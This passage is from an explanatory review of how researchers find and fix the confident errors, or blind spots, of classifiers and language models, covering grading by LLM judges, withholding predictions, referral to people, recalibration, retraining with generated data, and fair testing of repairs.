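Researchers must also check whether free-text answers are right. Checking by hand is slow and expensive, so they usually use a program or another language model as the oracle.

In Sánchez's study, the measured share of errors made with high confidence depended heavily on how the answers were graded. The grading program searched each answer for the expected words or numbers, so it rejected "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". For one question, it also required a detail that wasn't part of the question. Only three companies' models happened to include that detail, which made them look better than the rest. Under the original grades, the models had stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers in the folders with irrelevant documents. A provisional automatic regrading lowered this to about 50%. Sánchez reviewed 34 answers that the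 regrading had changed from wrong to right, and found four of those changes unjustified.

Language models are more accurate judges when the case is clear. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared the judgments of eight models with the consensus of human annotators on 100 cases. The published error rates ranged from 3.8% to 10.1% on the 79 cases where the annotators were confident, and from 24% to 48% on the other 21.

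Even a fairly accurate judge flags many correct answers as wrong when real errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 confident answers are wrong and the judge makes a mistake on 5% of all answers, about half of the answers it flags will be correct. This share grows as models improve, unless the judges improve too. A person can recheck the flagged answers, which is much less work than checking all 1,000.

A judge from the same family as the tested model might also make the same mistakes. *Evaluation-as-Search* used GPT-5.2 models both as the searcher and as the assistant under test, so it checked its automatic evaluator against judges based on Claude Sonnet 4. Song and colleagues had five students check 1,000 of SEA's questions, and all the answers matched the Wikipedia paragraphs. But the students had the paragraph in front of them, so a question such as "In which year did the team win the cup?" would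 pass, even though a model given only the question has no way to identify the team.

The same problem can arise even when the judge makes no mistakes. Khaitan and colleagues checked every solution with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced valid solutions to two further problems, but only because the written versions had left out a condition that the original problems required. The researchers had to compare the statements with the original papers to discover the omission, and they counted neither problem as solved.

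## What is done with the errors once they are found

A successful search produces a list of confident errors and a description of a group that contains many of them, such as light-coated animals with a dog's face. There are four main ways to respond:

| Response | What it needs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold predictions for the group | A rule that recognises the group | Those cases get no answer |
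| Send the group to a person | The same rule, and a reviewer who is right more often than the model | The cost of reviewing, and the reviewer's own mistakes |
| Recalibrate the scores for the group | The same rule, and a random labelled sample of the group | The labels are still wrong |
| Retrain the model | Labelled cases from the group, and access to the model and usually its training data | Possible new errors elsewhere |

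The first three options leave the model unchanged, so a customer who rents a black-box model can use them. All three require recognising the group without knowing the true labels. A program that could reliably detect dogs' faces could often label the animals itself, so the rule for identifying the group may have to be cruder than the group's description.

### Withholding predictions

Suppose a model confidently labels 1,000 animals "cat" and is wrong about 60 of them. The search finds a group of 50 light animals with a dog's face, and the model is wrong about 40 of them. It is wrong about 44 of all 400 light animals.

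| Policy | Predictions given | Errors among them | Error rate | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every prediction | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| Withhold light animals with a dog's face | 950 | 20 | 2.1% | 10 |
| Withhold all light animals | 600 | 16 | 2.7% | 356 |

The share of cases that still get a prediction is called coverage. The narrow rule gives up 5% of coverage and removes two-thirds of the errors. The broad rule removes only four more errors but costs another 35% of coverage. In general, if a group makes up a share g of the cases and has an error rate of e_g, withholding it changes the overall error rate e to

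(e − g × e_g) / (1 − g)

which is lower than e only if the group is worse than average.

Most systems withhold predictions by confidence score instead of by group. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested this on a model that outlines liver tumours on scans. Keeping only the 70% of cases with the highest confidence reduced complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. But 66% of the withheld cases were tumours smaller than 5 mL, so the improvement came largely from excluding small tumours. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly cautions that a confidence threshold withholds predictions most often from the smallest subgroups of people, which tend to be minorities. Withholding predictions for a known blind spot deliberately leaves everyone in that group without one.

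### Sending the cases to a person

If a reviewer labels the 50 withheld animals and is right 90% of the time, about five of them will have the wrong label. All 1,000 animals then have a label, with about 25 errors instead of 60.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes an ideal referral rule, under which a case goes to a person if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. In a blind spot, the model's score is a poor guide to its chance of being right. A rule based on the scores would compare a reviewer's 85% accuracy with the model's 88% score and leave the white dogs with the model. The comparison should use the model's measured accuracy in that group, which is 20% in the example.

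The reviewer's accuracy can change too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their own system uses a reviewer's recent results to estimate how reliable that reviewer currently is, and it outperformed ordinary referral in tests with simulated reviewers. But it gets those results only for cases it has referred, so it has no record of how well people label a kind of image it has never sent them, such as white dogs.

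### Recalibrating the group

Recalibration replaces the model's score within the group with the accuracy measured there. If a random sample of 50 members contains 40 errors, the score for "cat" falls from 88% to 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. The label doesn't change, but an existing rule that sends low-scoring cases to a reviewer will now include these animals. If "cat" and "dog" are the only possible labels, a 20% chance of "cat" means an 80% chance of "dog", so the developers could instead reverse the label for the whole group.

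Recalibrating the scores for a flagged group requires a random sample of labeled cases from that group, so labels from a guided search are unsuitable. The new scores are valid only while the mix of cases in the group stays the same. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable health monitors, recommends recalibration for flagged groups, among other tools. It also advises developers who withhold or refer cases to report the resulting coverage and workload.

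### Retraining with the help of captions

The most direct way to retrain is to add the discovered errors, with their correct labels, to the training data. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, turned this into a loop that alternates between searching and retraining. They trained a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also included airplanes, giraffes and clocks. Each round works as follows:

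1. The classifier labels 1,000 photographs.
2. Five people describe each photograph. A program extracts the nouns and merges synonyms.
3. For each photograph with a confidence of at least 0.65, the program ranks the others by similarity twice, once using the features the classifier works with and once using the nouns. It compares the top 100 in each ranking.
4. The 100 photographs whose two rankings agree least go into the training data, labelled with the noun people used most.
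5. The developers retrain the classifier and draw another 1,000 photographs.

In one case, the classifier labelled a picture of an airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. The classifier may process such a picture much as it processes pictures of birds in flight, while people would caption it much as they caption pictures of other airplanes. A large disagreement like this suggests an error.

The table shows the results for a version that added only photographs of the three missing classes.

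| Round | Accuracy | Errors on missing classes | Errors on original classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 529 of 529 | 29 of 508 |
| 5 | 83% | 130 of 501 | 35 of 488 |
| 9 | 85% | 95 of 520 | 59 of 526 |

Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. By round 9, the error rate on the original classes had risen from 5.7% to 11.2%. This version also requires someone to know which classes are missing. A version that could add photographs of any class took ten rounds to reach 82%.

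The remaining errors also became easier to notice. In the first round, the average confidence in wrong labels for the missing classes was 0.785, compared with 0.678 for errors on the original classes. It fell significantly over the next two rounds. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier gives an airplane a score of 4 for "bird" and 0 for "zebra" and "train". Softmax turns this into a confidence in "bird" of

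e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1 + 1) = 96%

After retraining with a few airplanes, there is a fourth label, "airplane", with a score of 3.5. The confidence in "bird" is now

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^3.5 + 1 + 1) = 61%

The model still assigns the wrong label, but its confidence is now below 0.65, so the confident error has become a known unknown that a reviewer may see. Part of this drop was general, since confidence in correct labels also fell in the early rounds before recovering. Wrong labels continued to score lower than correct ones.

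Han and colleagues report that their method found more errors than the bandit and the coverage search, but the comparison leaves out the work of writing the captions. They used existing captions, whereas a developer without any would need 5,000 descriptions to choose 100 photographs. Because the method takes its labels from the captions, those descriptions would already label all 1,000 photographs, and the developer could compare these labels directly with the classifier's output. The selection was also not very precise at first. In the version open to all classes, 55 of the first 100 photographs chosen belonged to missing classes, compared with 51% of all the photographs in that round.

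### Extracting new classes without human labels

*Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to retrain a model without asking anyone for labels. The method, Random Test Sampling and Cross-Validation (RTSCV), takes a random sample of the cases the model receives in use, temporarily labels them all "new", and adds them to the training data. It then runs cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. RTSCV keeps the sampled cases that are still predicted to be "new" as an extra class, discards the rest of the sample, and retrains the model with that class included.

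Suppose the training data contain 500 light cats and no horses, and the sample contains 50 light cats and 20 horses, all labelled "new". Among light cats, the label "cat" outnumbers "new" by ten to one, so cross-validation will probably label the sampled cats "cat". The horses will probably stay in the extra class because every horse is labelled "new". The sample must be large enough to include the unfamiliar cases, but if it is too large, cross-validation may label ordinary cats "new" as well. In the experiments, the best sample size was 6% to 10% of the test cases.

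Abrahao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits after removing nine of the ten digits from the training data. The average F1 score rose from 21% to 97%, and from 54% to 91% in the harder of two tests on handwritten letters. But in these tests the training data lacked entire classes, and the photographs in other tests came from unrelated collections. The method assumes that the errors form a cluster that the model can separate from the known classes, which is less likely for white dogs and white cats. Even if the model could separate the white dogs, the retrained model would label them "new", and a person would still have to recognise them as dogs. The sample could also contain no examples from a rare blind spot.

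### Collecting more real cases

If developers can identify a group on which a model performs poorly, they can collect more training data from that group. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Its AUC was 0.986 over all patients but 0.81 for those with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. They added training cases from this group, taken from other hospitals in the same network, and kept the amount of other training data fixed. With 2,000 cases from the group, the model did about as well on it as on many of the other weak groups they had found, and its AUC for all patients also rose. They could not check the result outside the network, and AUC doesn't show whether the model's wrong predictions became less confident.

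More data of any kind could produce an improvement like this, so a good comparison adds the same number of randomly chosen cases. *HiBug2* makes this comparison for three image tasks, and the targeted cases helped more. Yu and colleagues, whose search links cases to their nearest neighbours, found the same for face photographs and chest X-rays, with the clearest benefit in the group where the model did worst. When new cases are unavailable, developers can give more weight to existing cases of the same kind. *GH-ESD* reports better detection of bicycles after training that emphasised those partly hidden by a person.

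### Writing new training cases

Some blind spots are too rare for developers to collect enough examples. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) extends the comparison of crowd workers and GPT-3.5 described earlier. Each writer again states a hypothesis about a known error, extends it to another possible weakness, and writes labelled texts to match both. These texts add 2% to the training data.

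The retrained models were Llama 2 7B and BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. They judged whether film reviews were positive, whether two sentences meant the same, and whether a sentence answered a question. Two attack programs altered words or letters in the test texts, and a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.65 counted as a confident error. Retraining reduced the number of these errors by 19% on average (22% with texts from GPT-3.5 and 16% with texts from people).

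These averages are close to those from pooling the errors from all 12 tests, which gives the most weight to tests with many errors. If every test counts equally, the reductions are 23% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for people, so the evidence that GPT-3.5 wrote better training texts is weak. Retraining on the known errors with corrected labels achieved a reduction of only 7% to 9%, which suggests that the newly written texts helped. The largest reduction, 56%, came from adding just 73 texts written by people, so few that chance differences between training runs could have greatly affected the result.

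Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within about one percentage point of the original, but all 12 retrained versions of Llama 2 became less accurate, by an average of 0.6 points.

### Tests with newer models

BERT dates from 2018, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, so results from them may not apply to current models. In *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025), Song, Razdan and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.3 70B to group the errors of Llama 3.2 1B and write training data for each group. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the smaller model's accuracy on separate test questions rose from 24% to 51%. AugGPT, which adds generated data without analysing these errors, reached 45%. On a test of school mathematics, the error-based method raised accuracy only from 28% to 30%.

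Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write new training questions, based on existing ones, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing existing questions on which the smaller model was uncertain worked at least as well as having a large model choose them. It also worked better than choosing questions where the smaller model gave the correct answer a low probability, which would pick out confident errors. The best way to raise accuracy may therefore do little to reduce confident errors, but neither of these studies counted them.

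Generated data can also fix only part of a problem. *SafeFix* (2025) describes an image classifier with 13 failures on rare combinations of attributes. Generated images of pink fabric objects reduced the failures to seven, while images chosen only for the colour or only for the fabric left nine or ten. Too much generated data can do harm. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested language models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that performance stayed within 3% of normal when up to 20% of the training data was synthetic, but fell by 8% to 15% when the share was above 30%.

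### Why fewer known errors may not mean a better model

A retrained model may correct most of the known errors and still be no better than the old one. Suppose there are 200 difficult photographs, and each version of a model mislabels a random half of them, depending on its starting weights. The developers list the 100 that the current version mislabels. A new version trained on the same data will correct about 50 of the listed errors but mislabel about 50 of the other photographs, so the total will still be 100.

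The list also doesn't represent the cases the model is used on. In the example with 1,000 animals, retraining might reduce the errors in the group of 50 from 40 to 10. But if heavy emphasis on white dogs raised the error rate on the other 950 from 2.1% to 6%, it would add 37 errors, more than the 30 removed. This is a real risk, as errors on the original classes doubled in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

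Confident errors can also disappear from the count because the model has become less confident. With two labels and a threshold of 0.65, halving every logit turns an error at 77% confidence into one at 64.7%, which no longer counts. Something similar happened in the experiments by Lippmann and colleagues. After BERT was retrained on GPT-3.5's film reviews, its accuracy on reviews altered by one of the attacks rose only from 10.2% to 10.4%, but its confident errors fell from 1,882 to 1,241. Most of that reduction must have come from lower confidence in wrong labels. When a reviewer checks doubtful cases, this helps only if confidence in correct labels hasn't fallen just as much.

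In a separate check, the researchers created blind spots by removing reviews with certain positive or negative words from the training data. They then had GPT-3.5 write new reviews from exact descriptions of these gaps. Confident errors fell by 74% to 81%, compared with 31% for a model that had lost a similar number of reviews at random. Targeting the gaps therefore seems to have helped, although a developer would rarely have such exact descriptions.

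### What a fair test holds back

To test a repair, developers need two kinds of cases that were not used to make it. New cases from the blind spot show whether the repair works beyond the known errors, and a random sample from ordinary use shows whether it has made the model worse elsewhere.

Developers should set aside test cases before anyone studies the errors. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents, describes a careful way to do this. The developers divide difficult cases into training and test sets by source document, so that parts of the same page can't end up in both. They also keep near-duplicates and generated variants in the same set as the original. They take errors to study and examples for the model to imitate only from the training set. After each repair, they run the model on the test set and check for damage to other abilities. The report notes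 that this is not an independent final test, because they use the results to choose between repairs. An independent test would require a third set, used only once. The search for difficult cases selects those on which the model gives inconsistent answers, so it would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Developers should compare the old and new models' confident errors over the same share of test cases. If the old model scores 800 of 1,000 test cases above the threshold, they can count its errors among those 800 and the new model's errors among its own 800 most confident predictions. The new model then can't look better just because it is less confident overall. A third model, retrained with the same number of randomly chosen cases, would show how much of any improvement came from targeting the blind spot.

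When developers correct a model's blind spot, the improvement there is much easier to detect than any harm to its performance elsewhere. If the error rate in the blind spot falls from 80% to 20%, 30 new cases will usually be enough to show the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overall error rate from 6% to 7%, developers would need about 9,500 labelled cases for each model if they tested the old and new models on separate samples. Testing both models on the same cases can reduce that number, because they will make many of the same errors.
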